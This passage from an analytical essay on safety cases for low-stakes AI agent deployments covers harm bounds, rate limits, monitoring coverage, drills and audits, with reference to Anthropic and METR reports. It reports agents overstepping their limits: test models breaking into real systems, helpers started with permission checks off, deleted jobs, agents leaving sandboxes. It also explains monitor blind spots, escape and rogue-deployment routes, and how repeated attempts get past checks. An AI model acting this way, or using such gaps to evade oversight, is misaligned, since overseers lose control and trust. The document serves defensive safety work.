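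An agent with a harmful aim would have reason to choose such changes and make them when the people who could reverse them were away. The developer should therefore compare each undo period with how long people take to find the least noticeable mistakes. A 48-hour delay is enough for a company that checks its deleted volumes every morning, including weekends, but a company that closes from Friday to Monday needs a longer delay or someone on call.

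## Rate limits, monitoring and the time needed to respond

A company with someone on call still loses whatever its agent does before that person acts. The harm an agent can do before it stops is at most:

harm per action × actions per minute × minutes until the agent stops

Permission limits and backups reduce the harm per action, rate limits reduce the number of actions per minute, and monitoring reduces how long the harm continues. Knight Capital's router made about 89,000 trades a minute at an average loss of $115 each, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping it after five minutes instead of 45 would have limited the loss to about $51 million. A cap of about 9,900 trades a minute for the full 45 minutes would have had the same effect.

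The product is a true limit only if each factor is a worst-case value. If the person on call usually responds in five minutes but sleeps through one alarm in 50, the safety case has to use the length of a night's sleep as the response time. The harm per action also has to include effects that continue after the agent has stopped. For example, switching off the furniture maker's pricing agent would not correct a wrong price it had already set.

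Response time has several parts. Suppose an alarm goes off two minutes after a bad action, an employee needs 15 minutes to read the records and decide what to do, and cancelling the agent's credentials takes three more. A detector twice as fast would reduce the total from 20 minutes to 19. Letting the alarm pause the agent automatically would reduce it to about five, but every false alarm would then interrupt the agent's work.

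### Response time and latency

An agent usually takes far more actions before the developer can retrain it (the latency, k) than before someone can halt it. If an agent takes two actions a minute, a 20-minute response time allows 40 actions, while weekly retraining allows 20,160. If no action can cost more than $100, the maximum loss is $4,000 before a halt and about $2 million before retraining.

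Christiano's argument about long-run losses relies on latency, because only retraining makes the agent less likely to repeat a mistake. The claim that one burst of bad actions can't cause a catastrophe can rely on response time, but only if someone notices them. A bad action that sets off no alarm won't trigger a halt, so it may continue until the next retraining, or beyond it if the training signal misses it too.

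A developer may need both measures, because halting an agent ends one incident but the agent will have the same error rate when it restarts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar division between immediate and longer-term responses. After discovering strange behavior, the company expects to reverse its effects and look for similar cases, add security or monitoring patches in the short term, and change its training in the medium term.

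### Rate limits for the whole deployment

If an agent can send 60 emails a minute and the company needs 10 minutes to stop it, the agent could send 600 emails in that time. With a cap of five an hour, it could send at most five. The software has to apply the cap to any 60-minute period, because a counter that resets on the hour would allow five emails at 1:59 and five more at 2:00.

If the company runs 1,000 copies of the agent and caps each at five emails an hour, they can send 5,000 an hour between them. All 5,000 could leave in the first 10 minutes, over eight times as many as one agent could send in that time with no cap. The limit therefore has to cover the whole deployment, which is easiest if the mail server counts the emails. One faulty copy could use up a shared allowance and leave the others unable to work, so the company can also add a smaller cap for each copy.

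Copies can also multiply without anyone planning it, because many agents can start helper agents. Anthropic found very rare cases in which its model Mythos 5.1 started helpers with their permission checks switched off. If each helper gets its own rate limit, an agent can raise its combined limit by starting more helpers.

A rate limit should count whatever determines the amount of harm. An email to 10,000 customers is one message, so a limit on messages would barely restrict it, and the company should limit recipients instead. A limit of 50 payments a day would reduce the most that the furniture maker's agent could pay out in a day from $600,000 to $100,000, but it might hold up 60 small, valid bills. A limit of $50,000 a day would protect the company better and let all the small bills through.

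Rate limits give people more time to respond when a catastrophe takes many actions. If it would take 50 emails, a cap of five an hour ensures that at least nine hours pass between the first email and the last. Rate limits don't help when one action is enough, as when a single request deleted PocketOS's database.

Some harms that look like a single action take a long time to carry out, and a rate limit can make them take longer. Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, partly to protect its model weights, the terabytes of numbers that make up a trained model. At 100 megabits a second, copying two terabytes would take about 44 hours. The same limit would not protect a password, which fits in one short message.

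### Which actions to check, and when

Checking every action thoroughly would be slow and expensive, so developers single out high-impact actions, which could do serious or irreversible harm by themselves. The simplest method is to list the tools that can take such actions, such as those that delete, pay or publish. But the same tool can delete a temporary file or a customer database, so the software also has to check details such as the amount of money, the number of records and whether the target is a live system. It should get these details from the target and the credential, not from the agent's description. PocketOS's agent wrongly classified its target as a test copy, and a check that relied on that classification would have allowed the deletion.

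A check before execution holds the action until a rule, another model or a person has approved it. This can prevent the harm entirely, but it also delays legitimate actions. Review afterwards doesn't slow the agent down and can consider what the agent did next. But the action has already had its effect, so review helps only if someone can repair the damage or prevent more of it. Anthropic's April assessment calls this kind of monitoring unsuitable for unrecoverable actions.

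Most of Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's agents nevertheless happens after the agents have acted. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the description of this monitoring in the company's August 2026 Risk Report. One AI monitor reads all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software, but not what the model was responding to. It passes anything suspicious to a second monitor, which reads both. Regardless of what the first monitor flags, the second also samples 25% of the exchanges in which a common coding agent might take an impactful action, and 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use.

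The chance that a monitor samples an impactful exchange depends on both these percentages and the number of such exchanges in the run. If the sampling is random, the second monitor has a 94% chance of sampling at least one impactful exchange in a run with 10, and a 25% chance in a run with only one. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance is only 2% even with 10 impactful exchanges.

Review afterwards can also come very late. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the sessions in which models entered real organizations' systems lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, which cites a company filing. Nobody stopped the models, but Anthropic has since built a classifier that recognizes in real time when a model is aggressively probing a test environment or trying to escape from it.

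### A simulation of selective checking

Software that sends the agent's least certain actions for checking will waste many checks on actions that would do little harm. A search and an irreversible bank transfer might each have a 20% chance of being wrong, but a bad search wastes only a few seconds. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested software that estimates both the chance that an action is wrong and the harm it would do. The software then chooses whether to run the action, verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person, taking into account the resources each check uses.

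The results are entirely simulated. Each run had 20 invented actions, of which 14% on average were irreversible. Apart from the version with no checks, every method in the table had the same computing budget and the same kinds of check available:

| How the software chose actions to check | Runs with a seriously harmful error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| Most likely to be wrong | 14.8% | 6.9% |
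| Most harmful if wrong | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Highest chance of error × harm | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |

Taking harm into account clearly helped. CASEL's advantage over the simpler rules was that it needed fewer human approvals, though it let serious errors through slightly more often. When Zhang and colleagues allowed CASEL only to verify actions, without sandboxes or human approval, the share of runs with a seriously harmful error rose to 15.5%.

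Adding a total risk budget for each run raised the share of harmful runs from 7.0% to 11.8% with the same amount of compute. Once a run had exhausted its budget, the software used its remaining checks on late actions that posed little risk.

For their simulation, Zhang and colleagues assumed that verification leaves 42% of errors in place, a sandbox trial 15% and human approval 4%. They didn't measure these rates, so a developer can use the study to compare ways to allocate checks, but not to estimate a harm rate. The 4% figure matters most, because the safest rules in the table also rely most heavily on people.

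### The burden on human approvers

Suppose a company runs 100 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day. If 8.7% of actions need approval, as in the simulation, its staff will receive 8,700 requests a day. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, that is full-time work for about nine people. Waghmare and Sufi's recorded runs had about one request for every five actions, and at that rate the company would need about 21 people.

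Almost all of these requests would be fine. If one action in 10,000 is bad, the agents take 10 bad actions a day. Even if the software sends all 10 for approval, only one request in 870 is bad. An employee who approved every request without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time but would stop none of the bad actions.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are paying attention. A company could test this by mixing in harmless requests that reviewers ought to reject. If they reject 60 out of 100, the safety case should assume that reviewers catch about 60% of bad actions of that kind, and perhaps less for subtler ones. The company should repeat the test after some months, when the work has become routine.

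Approvers also need the right information. A request to "delete unused volume" might look routine to an attentive employee, but not if it read "delete the live customer database and its backups". If nobody answers, the software has to refuse the action, because otherwise an agent could bypass approval by sending its request in the middle of the night.

### Anthropic's argument from repeated attempts

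Review afterwards can prevent a catastrophe if the catastrophe takes several attempts and someone catches an early one. Claim 5 of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report makes this argument about the company's internal use of its models. For threats that the company could reverse, it has four steps:

1. A model that tried to cause serious harm would probably try several times.
2. Many of these tries would happen where monitoring looks.
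3. Monitoring would probably detect at least one of them.
4. Anthropic would then probably stop the harm.

The argument does not cover a model that quietly underperforms across much of its research, a case Anthropic addresses separately. It also assumes that any harmful tendency is either already known or appears only in particular contexts.

Anthropic's April assessment supports the first step with a calculation. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to attack and independently takes each with probability p. The chance that it attacks exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is highest when p = 1/n. For large n, this maximum is about 37%, so there is at least about a 63% chance that the model will either never attack or attack at least twice.

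The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that a model that attacks will probably attack again. When p = 1/n, there is a 37% chance that the model never attacks, a 37% chance that it attacks once and a 26% chance that it attacks more than once. Of the models that attack, 58% do so only once, and that share is higher if attacks are rarer. The first step is convincing only if a harmful model would attack often. With an average of five attacks, only about 3% of the models that attack would do so only once.

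For the second and third steps, suppose monitoring covers 80% of the places where the model works and detects 50% of the attempts there. Each attempt then has a 40% chance of being detected. If the attempts are independent, the chance of detecting at least one of five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

But if the fifth try completes the harm, monitoring must detect at least one of the first four, and the chance of that is 87%. A slow response reduces the chance further. Suppose the model tries once an hour and people need two and a half hours to act on an alarm. They can prevent the fifth try only if monitoring detects the first or second, and the chance of that is 64%.

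A person also has to see what the software detects. In Anthropic's system, further software filters the flags, and researchers review about 50 runs a week by hand. When Anthropic tested the filter in April by hiding records of five staged attacks in a day's traffic, it forwarded four. If that rate held generally, the chance of detecting each try would fall from 40% to 32%, and the chance of catching at least one of the first four tries from 87% to 79%. In real use, the monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the filter forwarded neither. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the filter focuses on routes to catastrophe.

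The last step depends on people recognizing what they have found. thezvi doubts that a dangerous attempt would stand out from the lesser misbehavior that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. An investigator might conclude that the model was just overeager, fix that one case, and let the rest continue. Anthropic wrote in April that it had not evaluated how well its investigations catch misaligned models.

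### When every attempt meets the same blind spot

More tries make detection more likely only if each one gives the monitor a fresh chance, as with repeated debates about a paper. Suppose the monitor detects half of tries because it always detects half of the possible methods and never detects the others. If the model uses the same method every time, more tries can't raise the chance of detection above 50%. If the model also works in the same place every time, and monitoring either covers that place or doesn't, the chance stays at 40%.

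| Tries before the one that completes the harm | Independent tries | Same method each time | Same method and same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 87% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 40% |

All three versions have the same detection rate for a single try, so a developer who measured only that rate could not tell them apart. The developer would have to test each kind of attack repeatedly and look at the results for each kind separately. In an outside test that Anthropic reported in April, Anthropic's monitor caught most kinds of attack but almost never caught the most successful one.

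Anthropic argues that its models don't know where the gaps in its monitoring are. When asked to guess the most important weaknesses, the models did not name the known ones. Anthropic concluded that incomplete coverage probably has the same effect as a somewhat lower detection rate, rather than giving a model a gap it could reliably exploit. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the August report is more cautious and says that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe.

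A model's actions can also stay in a monitoring blind spot even if the model has no information about it. Anthropic's models entered real organizations' systems in seven test runs. If each run had independently had a 40% chance of detection, the company would have had a 97% chance of catching at least one. But its automated monitoring did not cover most tests, so the runs shared the same gap. As thezvi points out, the company noticed the incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

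Using a model to check itself may create another blind spot. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Claude now assesses many of its conversations with users immediately after responding. It flags 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. This is a cheap way to find harmful conversations, but the comparison can't count those that both systems miss.

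Monitors that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same things. A company could combine an AI monitor with fixed rules, random human review and alarms that respond to effects, such as a sudden fall in the number of records in a database. Alarms that respond to effects work even if nobody is watching the agent. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, and that Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone.

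### Irreversible threats

If the first successful attempt causes irreversible harm, there may be no earlier attempt to catch. Monitoring might still detect it 40% of the time, but only after it had succeeded. Anthropic therefore argues separately that it would probably stop irreversible threats. The routes to irreversible harm it considers most likely are a model copying its weights out of the company to run elsewhere, and a model setting up a lasting "rogue deployment" inside the company, where it could work without people's knowledge or control.

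thezvi is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably prevent an escape, and sees no reason to presume that an escaped model would do little harm. On rogue deployments, thezvi accepts that Anthropic would probably notice one as large as its definition requires, but that leaves smaller ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarizes the research organization's own study of several AI companies, concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one.

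For these threats, the safety case has to rely mainly on checks that block an action before it happens. Repetition now helps the model, because each attempt is another chance to get through. If a check blocks 99% of attempts independently, one attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, but the chance that at least one of five does is 4.9%. A developer can keep the chance close to 1% by halting the agent after the first blocked attempt until someone has investigated. Many systems instead return an error message and let the agent try something else.

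A developer can sometimes slow an irreversible action enough to stop it before it finishes. If copying a model's weights takes 44 hours, the developer loses nothing permanently until enough of the copy has left to be useful. If an alarm went off in the first hour and the developer halted the transfer in the second, less than 5% of the data would have left.

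## How a low-stakes claim is checked

An argument that a deployment is low-stakes depends on facts such as how fast data can leave, who can delete the backups and how soon someone would stop the agent. A developer can be wrong about any of them, and different facts need different evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling by experts | Which actions could cause serious harm, and how many it would take | Attacks that nobody on the team imagined |
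| Configuration audit | Whether the live settings match the intended ones | Unlisted channels, flaws in the software, later changes |
| Adversarial testing of the environment | Whether a capable attacker gets past a barrier | Attacks that need more skill or time than the testers had |
| Timed drills | How long detection, shutdown and recovery take | Incidents that look ambiguous or happen at a bad time |
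| Log review | What agents have done in real use | Anything that nobody recorded or recognized |
| External review | Whether the argument convinces someone with less to gain from it | Whatever the developer withholds |

### Threat models and configuration audits

Threat modeling comes first, because people rarely audit or test a route to harm that they haven't listed. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotage of safety research, and claims that this list is sufficient. thezvi objects that the company worked out its answer to each threat knowing what was on the list, so the answers are weak evidence about threats it didn't think of. They would be better evidence if the eight threats were like a held-out test set, which researchers keep out of a model's training to see how it handles unfamiliar examples.

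The summer's events give this objection some support. The August report has no separate chapter on hacking, yet rud.is calls hacking the biggest driver of change in the document. In the company's defense, the list covers only catastrophes, and the summer's intrusions were far from catastrophic.

A developer can estimate how many harmful channels are missing from its list by having two teams compile lists separately. Suppose one team finds 12 channels, the other finds 10, and eight appear on both lists. The first team found 80% of the second team's channels. If it also found 80% of all the channels, there are about 15, and the teams have found 14 of them between them. If only four channels appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, and the teams would have found 18. The estimate is too optimistic if the teams have similar backgrounds and overlook the same channels.

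Anthropic has some evidence of this kind about its monitoring. A staff member at the research organization METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several weaknesses that were new to Anthropic. The company said none was as severe as those it already knew about. thezvi first took this as good news, but then changed position because it means the company knew of worse weaknesses.

A configuration audit compares the live settings with the intended ones, and the two often differ. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them, including misconfigurations and tasks that a model could cheat on.

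An auditor also has to check that a control works. According to thezvi, Anthropic discovered that misconfigured filters had failed to keep certain research transcripts out of its training data for several generations of models. Confirming that the filters existed would not have revealed the fault, but an auditor who ran a known transcript through them and checked whether it was removed would probably have found it the same day.

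Even a thorough audit covers only the systems it includes. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work this spring. It later wrote that its work on containing and monitoring agents had not covered evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments.

### Attacks and drills

In adversarial testing, people or AI models try to break through the barriers. Anthropic advises its testing partners to do this at length before an evaluation that they may run thousands of times. Suppose a model finds a way out once in 500 attempts. Twenty trial attacks have only a 4% chance of finding the way out, but 2,000 evaluation runs have a 98% chance of including at least one escape.

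Drills measure the response time. The furniture maker could put a wrong price on a lamp, block orders for it, and record how long it takes for an alarm to go off, an employee to read it, someone to stop the pricing agent, and the right price to be restored. Staff will respond better to a drill they expect on a Tuesday morning than to an unexpected one on a holiday weekend, so the company should choose the times at random and tell nobody in advance.

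One drill can reveal a slow response, but it takes many to show that slow responses are rare. If 20 drills all finish within 30 minutes, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of incidents would take longer. To lower that limit to 1%, it would need 299 successful drills, or one a week for almost six years. An automatic shutdown is easier to check because the company can trigger it hundreds of times in an afternoon.

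Most drills begin with a clear alarm, but the first sign of a real incident may only look odd. US Representative Casar (2026) pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that in late May an OpenAI team saw agents communicating without authorization, but nobody escalated it. A more realistic drill would show an ordinary employee a puzzling log entry and measure how long the employee took to reach someone with the authority to stop the agent.

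### What a clean test record can support

Suppose an agent causes a serious failure in a fraction p of its runs. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, a developer can rule out, at 95% confidence, any value of p that would have given such a result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The developer can't use those runs to support a failure rate below 3/n:

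| Highest failure rate the developer wants to claim | Clean runs needed | Time at 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years |

These figures assume that the test produces no failures. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million runs to support a failure rate of one in a million.

Anthropic's first review of its evaluation logs found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, a 1,000-run test would have about a 4% chance of finding any, and a developer would need about 70,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%. After 1,000 clean runs, the developer could claim only that the rate was below three in 1,000, which is about 70 times the rate in the logs.

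These calculations treat runs as independent, but Anthropic's six runs were not. Four of them reached the same company, and all six happened in environments with the same mistaken internet connection. Anthropic writes that in one exercise the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Repeating a different exercise, however many times, would not have revealed that problem.

When faults belong to particular exercises, running many different exercises matters more than repeating each one many times. Suppose a developer has 500 exercises, one of which contains a fault that causes a failure in 10% of its runs, and the developer can do 1,000 runs in total. If it picks 10 exercises at random and runs each 100 times, it has a 2% chance of finding the fault. If it runs all 500 exercises twice, it has a 19% chance.

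A test also has to resemble real use, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. Running the same test more times would not fix this problem, which thezvi argues undermines test results most when a model is dangerously misaligned.

### Proving what a credential cannot do

A model's behavior varies from run to run, so a developer has to count how often a behavior occurs across many runs. A permission system normally applies fixed rules, so if it blocks a request to delete a backup, it will block that request every time until someone changes the rules. The developer therefore needs to find out whether the system permits a different request that would have the same effect as deleting the backup.

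Software can search for one systematically:

1. List everything that the agent's credential permits, using the rules on the live system.
2. Add anything that those permissions would let the agent obtain, such as another credential it can read or a role it can give itself.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.
4. Check whether the final list includes any way to destroy the backups, such as deleting them, overwriting them, shortening the time the system keeps them or erasing the key that decrypts them.

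Suppose the agent's credential can't delete backups but can read a settings file that contains an administrator's password. The first pass adds the password to the list and the second adds everything the administrator can do, so the check fails. The company can then remove the password and run the search again.

If the check succeeds, no agent using the credential can destroy the backups through any sequence of permitted requests, even if the agent has a harmful aim or runs on a more capable model. No number of clean test runs could support such a broad conclusion. PocketOS thought its agent's credential could only manage web addresses, but the first step of this search would have shown that it could do more.

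However, the proof covers only the written rules, and it assumes that the list is complete and that the software enforces it correctly. OpenAI's models left their sandbox through a service with unknown flaws, so a valid proof about that service's rules could still have given no protection. An agent could also persuade an employee to delete the backups. The developer should therefore try to delete a disposable backup with the agent's credential, have skilled attackers look for flaws in the software, and repeat the search whenever the rules change.

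### Gaps in the logs

Logs record what agents did in real work, which tests can only imitate, but logs have gaps. One incident in Anthropic's August report involved an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. According to rud.is, the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started helper agents that skipped permission checks. One of them deleted computing jobs, which alerted the company.

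The failed assumption was that monitoring would cover agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. The company now has controls that would very likely have stopped the helpers from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

The same fault can also disable both a safeguard and its log. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the work of outside contractors who rate the models' answers. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the empty record looked like good behavior. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found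 no evidence of concerning misuse.

It helps to have a second, independent log. Casar asked whether anyone had kept network logs for the test environments in which Anthropic's models reached the internet, and who was responsible for reading them. A network log records every connection, regardless of what the model believed or wrote. An alert for any outgoing connection from a supposedly isolated environment could have exposed the mistake without anyone interpreting the model's behavior.

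People can read only a small part of a large log. One person would need about 400 working years to read the 9.2 million suspicious transcripts in Anthropic's second search, at five minutes each. Filtering leaves fewer transcripts to read but can remove the ones reviewers most need to see. thezvi reports that one stage of Anthropic's monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also removed most of the real ones. Human reviewers make the same kind of error. Anthropic found its staff had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

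### Anthropic's ratings of its own risk

Anthropic has published several assessments of whether its models could cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* gave nearly the same rating to the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than for previous models. It raised the rating to low in its August report (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

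The main reason for the August change was the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets. Anthropic, which had not yet read the transcripts, wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". thezvi considers that rating misleading and leans towards "medium". They have no way to settle this because, as thezvi observes, the labels lack strict definitions. By contrast, a claim that staff always stop the agent within an hour can be refuted by a single drill in which they take longer.

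The February and August ratings also cover different things. February's threat model included models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". According to thezvi, August's explicitly excludes honest mistakes, so if the helper agent deleted those computing jobs by accident, the August rating doesn't cover it. A low-stakes claim has to cover such accidents, because an accidental deletion can do as much harm as a deliberate one.

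In August, Anthropic also corrected its February rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, changing it from very low but not negligible to low. At the time of the original rating, the contractors' filters had been off for about nine months without the company noticing. No test of the model's abilities or aims could have revealed the error, because the fault was in the deployment.

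Several claims in the August report assume that the models are unlikely to be good at deliberately undermining oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were wrong. A developer can make a low-stakes argument less fragile by relying, where possible, on limits that would hold even against a deceptive model, such as credentials that don't permit deleting backups.

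### METR's reviews

An outside reviewer can accept a developer's conclusion and still reject the argument for it. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that rated the risk from automated research as very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

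Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that answer made up 6% of the sample of 16. METR also criticized the argument for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any major field. A weak argument is a problem even when its conclusion is true, because the developer may reuse it for the next model, when the conclusion could be false. The furniture maker would have a similar problem if it only asked its accountants whether they would notice a wrong payment, because it would learn much more by running a drill.

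METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* looked at the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and described how it monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make those deployments highly robust against the companies' security measures. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months, so a company should not rely on this conclusion for long.

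METR disclosed limits on its independence. Any company could have left the project without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could remove their own confidential information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor especially relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced its judgment.

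### The dispute over access to logs

Casar's letter of September 2, 2026 followed an earlier one asking Anthropic for the logs of its models' intrusions. Anthropic had replied without releasing them, saying that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented what happened. Casar called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs. An outsider with the logs and access to the safeguards could replay the recorded actions and count how many the safeguards blocked.

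Casar also complained that Anthropic had not said which models, dates and kinds of test its 141,006 runs covered. Without those details, nobody can tell which other deployments the rate of six in 141,006 might apply to. Casar asked whether the company could confirm there had been only three incidents. A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, which it had found while preparing logs for a review by METR. Preparing for an outside review can therefore help a company find incidents it missed, even before the reviewers have read anything.

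Anthropic says its August report leaves out details of known weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. This is a good reason, because a model that knew where monitoring was weak could act there. But without the details, readers can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. The report also lists 10 controls that protect the company's model weights and removes the caveats on six. According to rud.is, it doesn't identify which six.

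The company's reason for keeping its monitoring secret applies less to logs of past intrusions, although those logs might contain victims' private data or usable attack methods. A company can reduce both risks by letting a few reviewers read the full material under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic offered this for its April assessment and asked the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. In September, it also published the transcript of a run in which Mythos 5 took offensive actions.

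Laws that require companies to report incidents solve only part of the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that these duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and that finding incidents is expensive. A company that searches its logs less carefully will have less to report. Rules about what companies must record and how often they must search those records would reduce the advantage of searching less.

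### What a reviewer should demand

A reviewer should first ask the developer for a complete list of the channels through which the agent can affect the world, along with the assumed catastrophe threshold Z and response time. With these, the reviewer can redo the central calculation.

Suppose the furniture maker could not accept a loss of $200,000. Its invoice agent can pay up to $2,000 at a time, so losing that much would take at least 100 wrong payments, which makes Z 100. The bank also limits the agent to $50,000 in any 24 hours. The company assumes its longest response time is 62 hours, from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday. In that time, the agent could reach the bank's limit three times and lose $150,000, the equivalent of 75 full-sized payments.

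A reviewer who checked the claim against a calendar would find that it fails on long weekends. If Monday is a public holiday, the response time is 86 hours, and the agent could use its full daily limit a fourth time. The loss would reach $200,000, and the deployment would no longer be low-stakes. The company could have someone check payments on Saturdays or lower the daily limit before long weekends.

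Each assumption also needs a named owner, a person who has to know whether it is still true. The helper agents on Anthropic's cluster skipped their permission checks because nobody had revisited old instructions. For the invoice agent, the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of channels is complete | Lists from two separate teams, checked against the live system | IT manager | A new tool, or another agent that can send this one messages |
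| The agent can't change suppliers' account numbers | A search of the permission rules and a failed attempt with the agent's login | IT manager | Any new permission or change to the rules |
| The bank enforces both payment limits | Test payments just above each limit, to an account the company owns | Finance director | A higher limit or a change to the bank's system |
| Someone stops the agent within 62 hours | Unannounced drills, including at weekends | Head of accounts | A public holiday or a vacant post |
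| The company can absorb a loss of $150,000 | The latest accounts | Chief executive | A fall in cash reserves |

The last column matters because a deployment can become high-stakes without anyone deciding that it should. A new permission may be dangerous in combination with an old one. Reducing human review can also raise the stakes, even if the permissions don't change. In its February report, Anthropic considered serious sabotage very unlikely for unreliable models whose work people heavily review, but highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with little oversight. An incident at another company that uses the same supplier should also prompt a new check, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own logs.

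The developer can use software to enforce some of these conditions. Before the agent starts, the software would compare its model version, tools and permissions with those in the safety case, and block it if anything differed. Someone would then have to renew the case before the agent could run again. Anthropic adopted a similar rule after its April freeze, requiring every repaired training environment to pass a new review before it was used again.

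Parts of the case can still hold when the model changes. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. How broad such a scope can be depends on the evidence. If the furniture maker upgraded the model behind its agent, its search of the permission rules would still be valid, because the search covered everything that any holder of the login could do. But the company would have to repeat any test of whether the agent could break through a barrier.

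## Do agents that do AI research stay low-stakes?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that does AI research can be low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues think the agent in their offline data center is plausibly low-stakes. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) imagine a different agent inside an AI company and call its deployment high-stakes.

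Their agent builds datasets for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job. One dataset might teach a model to turn a partner company's invoices into spreadsheets. The agent can run code in a sandbox, generate data with other models, and use the company's code and internal chat, but it has no unrestricted internet access. It could change some payment details in a dataset so that the fine-tuned model sends a partner's money to the wrong account.

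Balesni and colleagues call this high-stakes because the agent can directly influence future AI systems and works alone for long stretches. The offline agent also works alone, for 12 hours at a time, so the disagreement comes mostly from how the work is used. Researchers read the offline agent's paper and decide what to do about it, whereas a dataset goes into training, perhaps with most of it unread. If the offline agent produced datasets instead of papers, resetting its machines would not stop a bad dataset from affecting the next model.

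The two groups differ less about what counts as harm. Both treat undetected sabotage as unacceptable even before it hurts anyone. Anthropic takes a similar approach in its April assessment, because it expects most catastrophes of this kind to involve such an intermediate step. But Balesni and colleagues also count a significant delay to safety research as harm, and an agent could cause one without writing anything false, for example by taking three times as long as necessary over every safety question.

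Buhl and colleagues limit their claim to models that are not extremely superhuman. They write that the claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, but that earlier systems, used under careful conditions, might still do research that helps make later ones safe.

### Five premises

The case for low stakes depends on five premises:

1. The agent's results are its only way to affect the outside world.
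2. Someone checks every result before anyone uses it.
3. No single result changes much.
4. Errors in separate runs do not add up.
5. The developer can withdraw a false result.

Agents in an offline data center can affect the outside world almost only through their results, but most research agents have other channels. The dataset agent can message employees and edit shared code. Even agents in separate sandboxes may have a channel nobody planned, as OpenAI's agents did when they left each other notes. According to thezvi, Anthropic now mostly assumes that a model may be able to escape its sandbox.

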